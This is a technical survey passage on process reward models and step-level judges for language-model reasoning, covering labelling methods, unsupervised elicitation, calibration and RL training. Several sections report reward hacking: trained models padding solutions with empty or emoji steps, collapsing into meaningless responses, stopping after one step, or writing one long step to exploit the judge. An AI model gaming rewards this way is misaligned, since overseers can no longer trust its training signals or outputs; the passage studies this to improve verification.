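Two Qwen3 models were trained on 5,000 corrupted ProntoQA puzzles that require four deductions each. On new puzzles with three or five deductions, the larger model got about 96% of the labels right, compared with about 66% for a prompted judge. The larger model may have learned the rule about "not", because the training and test puzzles were corrupted in the same way.

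Step labels can also help to repair a rationale. In ProntoQA, a program can negate every step that the trained model marks as false and then ask for the answer again. The table, with figures from Kim and colleagues, shows how often Qwen3-8B then gave the right answer to these true-or-false questions:

| Rationale in the prompt | 3 deductions | 4 deductions | 5 deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
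| Repaired with a prompted judge's labels | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Repaired with the trained model's labels | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

These gains almost disappear when the errors are natural. On rationales that Qwen3-4B wrote itself, the same kind of repair raised accuracy on ProntoQA only from 71.2% to 73.0%. On CommonsenseQA, a model rewrote the rationales using the trained model's labels, and accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.6%. With a prompted judge's labels instead, it rose to 74.9%.

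Kim and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck is the model's ability to reason its way to a correction. That seems plausible for CommonsenseQA, where the model has to replace a wrong step with a better one. In ProntoQA, correcting a wrong step only requires negating it, so a model that struggles there may have written a rationale that lacks a necessary step, which labelling the existing steps cannot supply.

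### Verdicts that predict each other

Without the right answer, something else has to distinguish good labellings from bad ones. One option is to judge many solutions together and look for verdicts that fit each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this for whole solutions. They search for the verdicts v that maximise

Σᵢ log p(vᵢ | solution i, all other solutions with their verdicts)

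Suppose five of ten solutions are right. The model can predict the tenth verdict from the other nine if those nine follow correctness, because they act as demonstrations of that rule. Random verdicts suggest no rule, so the tenth is hard to predict.

Marking all ten as correct also makes every verdict easy to predict. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring, for example, that two different answers to a question never both count as correct. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the resulting verdicts judged GSM8K solutions with 77.0% accuracy, close to the 78.1% it reached when trained on the true verdicts.

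In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) use a one-directional version, in which each prediction depends only on the examples before it. They ran into the same problem, because when every earlier example has the same answer, the model gives that answer a high probability for the next one.

Verdicts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes these methods as favouring labels with a short description, whose length is determined by the pretrained model's probabilities. Labels that follow any simple, familiar rule can meet this criterion. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing would lead the model to that rule.

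Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, show that models can apply a more prominent rule instead of the intended one. When models were asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method tested, including repeated prompting with the model's own labels, gave verdicts that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On GSM8K, adding a remark that some character agreed with one of two solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Someone without true labels would not notice such a failure.

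### Training a judge on joint scores

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* applies joint scoring to steps. It asks only where the first error is, so a solution with T steps has T + 1 possible verdicts instead of 2^T. To score the verdict that step j is the first error, a program writes a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step j. The score is the log-probability of those markers:

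S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺ₜ

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two markers, rescaled to add up to 1. If the verdict is that there is no error, every step gets a plus sign and the first term drops out. Suppose that a model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 after the three steps of a solution:

| Verdict | Markers | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at step 1 | − | 0.1 | −2.30 |
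| Error at step 2 | + − | 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 | −0.62 |
| Error at step 3 | + + − | 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.11 | −2.23 |
| No error | + + + | 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.25 | −1.38 |

To compute the joint score, the program concatenates about 13 marked solutions and averages their scores. The markers on earlier solutions serve as demonstrations for later ones, although these markers are guesses. With six steps per solution, 13 solutions have 7¹³ (about 97 billion) possible sets of verdicts.

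The method trains a judge by reinforcement learning instead of searching through these sets. The judge proposes an error position for each solution, and the joint score is the reward. A second term rewards the judge for spreading its probability over several positions. Both the scorer and the judge start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the training solutions come from PRM800K with the human labels removed. Once trained, the judge reads each solution separately.

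Here too, the score favours giving every solution the same verdict, either an error at the first step or no error at all. The method subtracts a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch gets these two verdicts. The penalty makes a mild assumption about the data, but it could do harm if nearly all the solutions were correct. The spreading term also needs tuning. When it was too weak, the judge put almost all its probability on a single verdict for each solution early in training and reached the highest joint scores, which the paper treats as a sign of possible over-optimisation.

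### What the trained judge gained

On ProcessBench, the comparison is with the same Qwen model scoring each solution on its own by the formula for S(j):

| Problems | Flawed solutions: error located (%) | Sound solutions: passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37 → 44 | 75 → 89 | 49.8 → 58.3 |
| MATH | 33 → 41 | 61 → 72 | 42.8 → 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22 → 35 | 46 → 55 | 29.4 → 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 → 34 | 44 → 48 | 26.6 → 39.8 |

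The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points is the rise from 19% to 34% in the last row. The improvement is real and required no labels, but the trained judge still misses two thirds of the errors in that set and flags errors in half of the error-free solutions. Its average F1 score is 48, 10 points below a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

The baseline is weak because it must choose a marker without writing any reasoning. The paper attributes the gains to joint scoring, but the judge was also trained. The paper reports no test of a judge trained on separate scores, which could show how much joint scoring contributes.

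Another limitation of the markers is that each depends only on the text before it, so a later contradiction cannot change the verdict on an earlier step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that step-by-step checking may therefore reject the step where an error becomes visible instead of the one that introduced it. Veracity search avoids this problem because its labels come after the whole rationale.

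It is also unknown whether joint scoring would help the strongest current models, which can locate many errors when simply asked. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6-Astra looked for errors in wrong solutions without seeing the right answers, and a second model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled errors. This check could not reveal errors that GPT-6-Astra missed, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

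### Failures under reinforcement learning

The unsupervised judge did better as a training reward than its ProcessBench scores suggest. The paper compares it with a supervised judge, trained on the same solutions with human labels. Two Qwen mathematics models completed training on the unsupervised judge's scores alone, with no sign of over-optimisation. The smaller one ended about 4 points more accurate than a copy rewarded for correct final answers. When the supervised judge was the only reward, both models eventually collapsed into writing empty or meaningless responses, which that judge scored highly.

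The unsupervised judge did fail with a more general model, Qwen2.5-7B. After about 100 rounds of training, the model began to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. The judge scored this 0.99, which is right as a measure of step correctness. But the reward was roughly the lowest score of any step, so writing more steps could only lower it.

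To find out why the two judges failed differently, the paper trained a third by ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised judge's labels. The empty responses did not return, which suggests that the labels matter more here than the training method. But the model still exploited the reward by writing its entire solution as a single long step.

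## Process reward models and what their labels teach them

Most process reward models (PRMs) learn from labelled steps. The labels can come from people, from a prompted judge, or from a program that tries to finish the solution from each step and checks the answer. These methods label different things, so two PRMs with the same design can give the same step very different scores.

Let yᵢ be the label of step i, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let rᵢ be the PRM's score for it, between 0 and 1. Training usually minimises

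−Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

With cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step's label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0. If the model cannot distinguish between a group of steps and 70% of them are labelled 1, giving each a score of 0.7 minimizes their average loss. The score therefore estimates how often the labelling method would give such a step the label 1. This is the probability that the step is correct only if a label of 1 means the step is correct.

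### Labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label the steps in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition problems. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, even a correct one whose calculation is hard to check. Counting neutral steps as good worked best in practice, and it brings the labels close to marking whether each step is correct.

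The labellers knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. For most of the data, they stopped at the first step they labelled negative. They mainly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large PRM supplied the labels, selecting solutions in this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

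Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM picked a correct answer from 100 solutions 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller models on identical solutions labelled by the large PRM. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels. Both tests count correct final answers and do not measure how well the PRM finds incorrect steps.

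### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a program. A language model, the solver, finishes the solution N times from each step, and the program compares the answers with the known right one. If k of the N continuations are right, the step gets one of two labels:

- Soft label: k / N
- Hard label: 1 if k is at least 1, otherwise 0

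Both measure success probability for this particular solver. Suppose the question asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, which is 1. The table shows two possible first steps, with invented results for eight continuations by a weak solver:

| First step | Correct? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. | No | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
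| 7¹⁰⁰ = (5 + 2)¹⁰⁰, and every term of the expansion except 2¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of 5. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is false because the remainder is 2, but the solver still gets the right answer from the wrong number because 3⁴ = 81 and 2⁴ = 16 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The second step is true, but the solver tries to write out 2¹⁰⁰ in full and makes a mistake. If the solver succeeds from that step 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will then get the label 0.

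To check the method, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter solver, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made them less accurate, as expected if the solver sometimes recovers from false steps. If it does so 10% of the time, a false step gets the label 1 in 34% of cases with four continuations and in 81% with sixteen. But more continuations also make correct but hard steps less likely to be labelled 0, so no number of continuations removes both kinds of error. GRACE's labels, which come from alignment with a reference solution, need no solver but can penalise valid alternative methods.

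Generating continuations also takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that *OmegaPRM* reduces this compute by using binary search. In a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, it tests the middle step, then repeats this on the half that must contain the first error, so it needs about four tests instead of 16. The search assumes that the solver can still succeed before the first error and cannot succeed after it. Both assumptions fail in the example with 7¹⁰⁰.

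### Choosing answers and finding errors

Wang, Li and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their labels chose right answers to competition problems more often than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to having four times as much data, and to training solutions that resembled the ones to be ranked. In their 2025 study for the Qwen team at Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a PRM also finds errors. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources:

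| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 (%) | Finding the first error (ProcessBench F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM that was best at choosing answers was among the worst at finding errors. All four PRMs scored similarly at choosing answers, and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat them all. Their scores at finding errors differed widely, and training on human labels gave the best results with the least data.

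Success probability is a reasonable guide to which solution has the right answer, even when the solution contains a false step, so it doesn't reliably show whether each step is correct. Among solutions with a right answer and a false step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

How much the difference matters depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school questions, the new continuation labels gave a higher F1 score than human labels (74.0 against 68.2), presumably because the solver rarely fails on these questions after a correct step. On the hardest set, continuation labels scored 19.8 and human labels 44.3, and the PRM trained on continuation labels rejected almost half of the sound solutions.

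The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently across the steps of a solution. If the chance of success is 0.5 after each of three steps, the product of the scores is 0.125, but the solution still has a 0.5 chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on continuation labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge.

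They kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a prompted judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions met this condition, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They recommend calling a step wrong only when all eight continuations fail, if continuations are the only source of labels.

### Labels from judges and proof checkers

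A process reward model picks up the standards and blind spots of the judge that labels its training data. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for information, takes its labels from the open model QwQ-32B. The research team agreed with 84% of the step labels in a sample of 50 attempts. An audit of the labels found a Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for the reasoning between searches. That reasoning is labeled by whether a thought adds useful new information, which is partly a matter of taste.

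*LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model translates each step into Lean's language, and the step counts as correct if Lean accepts the translation. The label therefore depends on the translation as well as the mathematics. One solution used the true statement that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the library's theorem in a form that this version of Lean's library did not accept, so the step got the label "incorrect".

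Even accurate labels may not match a test's definition of an error. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of errors that one of *LeanPRM*'s PRMs reported too early rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in definition may explain this rise, but the cases have not been checked by hand.

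### Solutions that correct themselves

Labels that stop at the first error suit models that rarely correct their mistakes, but reasoning models often do. Suppose a model writes "9 + 4 = 12", then "Wait, 9 + 4 is 13", then "13 − 8 = 5". If everything after the first error counts as wrong, all three steps are labeled wrong, even though the last two are correct. Continuation labels have the opposite problem. A solver that corrects itself will probably still reach 5 from the false first step, so that step gets a high label.

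In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on three existing PRMs, using two sets of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one with errors that the model had corrected. Math-Shepherd's PRM classified 79% of the first set as correct but only 27% of the second. For Skywork-PRM the figures were 93% and 59%, and for Qwen's PRM 98% and 88%. A PRM can rightly give the false step "9 + 4 = 12" a low score, but it is wrong to reject the whole solution for an error that the solution has already corrected.

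Yang and colleagues changed the labelling rules so that a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error, but correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. They prompted a reasoning model to apply these rules and produce 1.7 million training samples. On steps from self-correcting solutions, the new PRM reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best existing PRM. About 61% of the steps were correct, so a PRM that accepted every step would score about 0.76, almost as high as the best existing one. The new PRM scores higher, but the test favours it by following its own labelling rules.

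The same study shows that continuation labels depend strongly on the solver. Two solvers, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. A score learned from a strong solver can therefore overestimate a weaker model's chance of success. Labelling about a million steps this way took 23,040 GPU-hours on A100s.

### PRMs that write a critique first

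The PRMs described so far are mostly classifiers, which output a score without explaining it. Others write out a check of the step before giving a verdict, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as "think" and then "judge". *GenPRM* (2025) also writes and runs code to check the step. Checking steps this way makes each verdict slower, but it lets the model use the reasoning ability it already has.

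That ability can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step, which gave them about 8,000 step labels. The PRMs trained on these critiques, called ThinkPRM, were better at finding errors than classifiers built on the same models and trained on 712,000 labels, with F1 scores up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. Training the largest ThinkPRM took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

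Much of the improvement over the untrained judges seems to come from more reliable output. Before training, these judges often solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or gave no readable verdict. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. The smallest model gained more than 70 points from training, and 1,000 examples are unlikely to have taught it enough mathematics to explain that gain.

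*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the critiques by reinforcement learning. It labels a step by how the step changes the success rate of 16 continuations. Under one of its rules, a step is bad if the success rate falls to 80% or less of its previous value. A step that cuts the rate from 60% to 30% is therefore bad, whereas Math-Shepherd's hard label would still be 1. The judge writes an analysis and a verdict, and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label.

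With a 7-billion-parameter model and the best labelling rule, StepWiser scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a classifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7. Tests with the 80% rule show what contributed:

| Version | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary training | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, critique first, unequal numbers of good and bad steps | 47.9 |
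| Full method | 60.5 |

The labels measure the probability of success, yet the judge became good at finding errors that people had marked. The prompt may help explain this, since the judge is told to look for explicit mistakes before it gives a verdict. Producing the labels still took a lot of computation (14 days on eight graphics processors), and training took another five days.

### Step judgements from outcome labels

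*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a method that needs no step labels for training. The model writes a critique, a label for each step and a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, whatever step labels the model gives. Training on only 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2.

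The idea is that a judge which checks the steps carefully will more often be right about the answer, so training reinforces careful checking. Fan and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let C be the critique, V the true step labels, O whether the final answer is right, and e the judge's error rate on O. Given what the model knows before it starts the critique:

I(C; V) ≥ H(O) − h(e) − H(O | V)

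The left side is the information the critique contains about the step labels. H(O) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and H(O | V) is the uncertainty that would remain if the judge knew the step labels. If the judge starts with even odds, H(O) is 1 bit. With an error rate of 10% and a remaining uncertainty of 0.1 bits, the critique must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the step labels.

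The theorem does not require the judge to find out which step is wrong. A critique consisting only of "the answer is wrong" would meet the bound, because a wrong answer implies that some step is wrong.

The evidence that judges find the first error is experimental. Two annotators examined 60 solutions and found that a TIPS judge had located the first error correctly in 47, and had explained it correctly in 38 of those. Training barely changed the thinking model's ability to solve competition problems, so better problem-solving does not explain why its step judgements improved. The improvement depended almost entirely on the critique, since training improved its judgements by 13.9 points when it wrote one and by only 0.7 when it had to give its labels at once.

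The shortcut that the theorem allows also appeared in practice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept improving at judging answers while its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning did not have this problem. This may explain an apparent conflict with Xiong and colleagues, whose judge beat one trained only on outcomes by 18 points, leading them to conclude that step labels were critical. Both of those judges started from Qwen2.5 models, and outcome labels seem to work best for models that already tend to check steps.

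TIPS also helped less with software agents, raising the share of attempts in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking found the first wrong action from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if no single step it took was wrong.

### Critique PRMs compared with prompted critiques

A few-shot critique prompt needs perhaps a dozen step labels, each with a written explanation, and no training. The prompted judges that Fan and colleagues compared had instructions but no worked critiques, so their scores show what a recent model can do with even less. Xiong and colleagues report the StepWiser score, and the other scores come from Fan and colleagues.

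| Judge | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |
| Classifier, 7B | PRM800K | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 8,000 human step labels | 59.1 |
| StepWiser, 7B | 16 continuations per step | 61.9 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Continuations and a stronger model's critiques | 77.6 |
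| TIPS, 4B | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

The base models differ in age and size, so the table doesn't compare the training methods fairly, but it does show how quickly prompting has caught up. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted without further training, now scores 63.8 and beats ThinkPRM, which is more than three times its size. A critique prompt is the cheaper way to get good verdicts for someone who can use a strong model. Training makes more sense for a small model that has to check many solutions.

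Generating a critique takes about the same amount of compute whether the judge is trained or prompted, though training can save some by preventing rambling critiques. ThinkPRM's critiques are typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, while a classifier scores every step in one pass over the solution.

### What a model learns from PRM scores

Early results from using PRM scores as rewards were encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, using a PRM to reward it after each step. Its accuracy on competition problems rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome reward model supplied the reward. But the PRM lost its advantage over a majority vote in choosing among the model's solutions. Choosing with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy before this training, against 35.1% for the vote, and 41.1% afterwards, against 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues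 think the PRM was too weak for the improved model, but the model may also have learned to write solutions that the PRM scores too highly.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for right answers plus the PRM's score for every step. The model learned to exploit the PRM by writing many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps that were a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on competition problems was 24.9% before this training and 11.2% after the first pass through the data. A copy rewarded only for right answers reached 30.6%.

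Even a step with no content, such as "ready", scored 0.12, and the total reward was the sum of the step scores, so a model could always earn more by writing more steps. A more accurate PRM would not fully solve this, because a true but useless line deserves a high score for correctness and leaves the success probability unchanged.

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the reward. Let rₖ be the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps.

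- **Clip** gives each step min(rₖ − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and bad ones cost something.
- **Delta** gives each step rₖ − rₖ₊₁, except that step K − 1 gets its own score and the last step gets 0.

For a four-step solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, Clip with η = 0.7 gives those steps rewards of 0, 0 and −0.4, and Delta gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The Delta rewards always add up to the first step's score, here 0.9, so extra steps cannot raise the total. The rewards from any later step onwards add up to that step's score, so the model still gains by making each step good.

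| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 30.6 |
| With PRM scores, after one pass | 11.2 |
| With Clip | 30.3 |
| With Delta | 30.7 |
| With both | 31.4 |

The changes prevented the collapse, but adding the PRM then improved results by less than one point over a reward for right answers alone. Clip also creates a new incentive to write short solutions, because no step can earn more than zero and a shorter solution has fewer steps that can lose reward. The reward for right answers counteracts this. Without it, a model might learn to stop early, as one did when its only reward was the unsupervised PRM's lowest step score.

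### PRMs beside checks of the final answer

Training for reasoning in 2026 still relies mainly on checks of the final answer, partly because PRMs bring small gains and risk being exploited. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM, as a learned model that training can exploit, brings back the weakness that final-answer checks had removed. The paper instead checks steps with fixed rules about what kind of output each operation must produce.

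However, rewarding only the answer can make the reasoning worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose chess moves and explain them. Rewarding only the best move raised its accuracy from 21% to 53%. But the average error in the winning chances it stated grew from 31 to 45 percentage points, and the share of explanations whose conclusion matched their own figures fell from 96% to 72%. When a chess engine and simple rules also checked the statements in the explanation, accuracy stayed the same, the error fell to 22 points and the share of consistent explanations rose to 98%. Results on arithmetic problems were similar.

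Most reasoning has no equivalent of a chess engine to evaluate each step, so PRMs can be useful there. *PRO-Step* uses a PRM to train models that search for information. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one to guide the writing of software tests, keeping the three highest-scoring lines of reasoning at each stage. Its labels come from continuations, and human checkers changed about 10% of the labels they reviewed.

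A PRM can also help without further training of the model that writes the solutions. Xiong and colleagues had StepWiser check each part of a solution as a model wrote it, and the model rewrote rejected parts up to five times. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.9% for the best classifier. The model's parameters never changed, so it could not learn to exploit the judge, but repeated rewriting could still select errors that the judge missed.

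## When a step score can be read as a probability

A program can pick the best of several solutions as long as better solutions score higher. It also needs an estimate of how often steps with a given score are wrong if it has to decide whether to accept a step or whether more samples are worth the compute. A judge or PRM can rank steps well and still give scores that are far from the actual frequency of correct steps.

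### Ranking and calibration

The table gives invented scores for five steps, three of them correct. The judge ranks them perfectly, since every correct step scores higher than every wrong one. But its lowest score is 0.82, which is much too high for a wrong step.

| Step | Correct? | Judge | Constant guess | Judge, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
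| 3 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | No | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | No | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

AUROC measures only how well a judge's scores rank correct steps above wrong ones. If a judge scores three correct steps above two wrong ones, the correct step scores higher in all six pairs of a correct and a wrong step, so the AUROC is 1. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves it at 1.

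Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct steps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of steps in bin b and n is the total. With five bins of width 0.2, all the judge's scores fall into the top bin. Their average is 0.91 and 60% of the steps are correct, so the ECE is 0.31.

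The Brier score is the average squared difference between each step's score and its label, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. The judge's is (0.02² + 0.05² + 0.08² + 0.88² + 0.82²) / 5 = 0.29.

The constant guess gives every step the base rate, which is the overall share of correct steps. Its ECE is zero because 60% of the steps scored 0.60 are correct. Its AUROC is only 0.5 because it can't distinguish wrong steps from correct ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that binned measures can reward a model for always giving the same score.

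The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones, but it can still be misleading. The constant guess scores 0.24, better than the judge's 0.29, although only the judge can tell the steps apart. Rescaling the judge's scores lowers its Brier score to 0.05, but ECE is unreliable when bins hold few steps. The rescaled scores have an ECE of 0.20 in the same five bins, mainly because most bins now hold a single step, so a correct step scored 0.70 counts as an error of 0.30.

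### Correct steps and eventual success

A score can only be calibrated for a particular event. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are correct, but a weak solver reaches the right answer from them only 30% of the time. If every step is scored 0.9, the scores are perfectly calibrated for correctness but have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 for reaching the right answer. With a stronger solver that reaches it 80% of the time, that ECE falls to 0.1, even though the steps and scores are the same.

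A PRM's scores can be far from the solver's chance of success because of how its training data was labelled. For the PRMs they released, Zhang and colleagues labelled a step wrong only if all eight continuations from it failed. Suppose the solver succeeds from a correct step 30% of the time. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. Leaving aside the extra filtering with a prompted judge, a PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would score the step 0.94. That is a reasonable score for a correct step, but it is about three times the solver's chance of success.

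### How much PRMs overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested how well PRM scores match success probability, mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of this PRM. Six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and each model then continued its own solutions eight times from every step. The researchers used the share of continuations from a step that reached the right answer as the true success probability.

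The PRM's scores were usually too high. Its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME, a harder high-school competition. Overestimation was worse for weaker models and harder problems. This is expected if the score mostly reflects whether a step is correct, because a weak model often fails to finish a hard problem even after a correct step. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore arises because the PRM learned to predict whether a step is correct but was tested on whether the model would go on to solve the problem.

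Standard recalibration methods fit one curve that converts old scores to new ones. This works if the scores are too high by a similar amount everywhere, but it did poorly on AIME when the curve was fitted to easier problems. Park and colleagues instead retrained the PRM's output layer and made small changes to its inner layers, using continuations from 500 training questions. The adjusted PRM can take into account the question and the step's position.

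It also outputs three numbers instead of one: the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. Let r be the output for quantile β and p the observed success rate. The training loss is

- β · (p − r) if r is too low
- (1 − β) · (r − p) if r is too high

For β = 0.1, an output that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of only 0.02. Training therefore lowers this output to a value that the true success rate should exceed about nine times in ten.

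After this training, the ECE of the median output on AIME was between 0.004 and 0.098. The lowest value was for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt, so always guessing zero would do about as well. For a Qwen model that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and solves 14%, the ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.07. The recalibration data included no AIME problems, so the PRM must at least have detected that these problems were harder.

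### Deciding how many samples to draw

Calibration makes no difference to picking the highest-scoring solution, but it matters for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one right answer with probability C, a program needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.99, this means 2 samples if p is 0.9, 7 if it is 0.5 and 44 if it is 0.1. Overestimating p therefore makes the program draw too few samples. If the PRM gives 0.9 when the true value is 0.1, the program draws 2 samples and has only a 19% chance of getting a right answer among them.

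Park and colleagues applied this rule with a limit of 64 samples, using the cautious 10% quantile as p. The original PRM then picked the best sample. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the models, with the share of the 64 samples used in brackets:

| Model and test | One sample | All 64 samples | Original PRM sets the number | Recalibrated PRM sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
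| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 (2%) | 46.2 (64%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 (2%) | 83.7 (23%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 (2%) | 18.0 (96%) |

The original PRM's estimates were so high that the program drew about one sample per question and gained almost nothing. With recalibrated estimates, it kept most of the benefit of 64 samples on MATH500 with less computation. On AIME it saved almost no computation, because it treated nearly every problem as hard.

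None of these accuracies is near the 99% target. The formula covers only whether the samples include a right answer, and the PRM still has to select it. Some problems are also too hard to solve in 64 attempts.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the three fixed quantiles with a full curve of possible success probabilities. Quantiles taken from this curve are always in the right order, whereas separately trained ones can cross, so that the 90% quantile is lower than the 50% one. On AIME, the method reduced the Brier score by 66% on average, compared with 47% for quantile regression.

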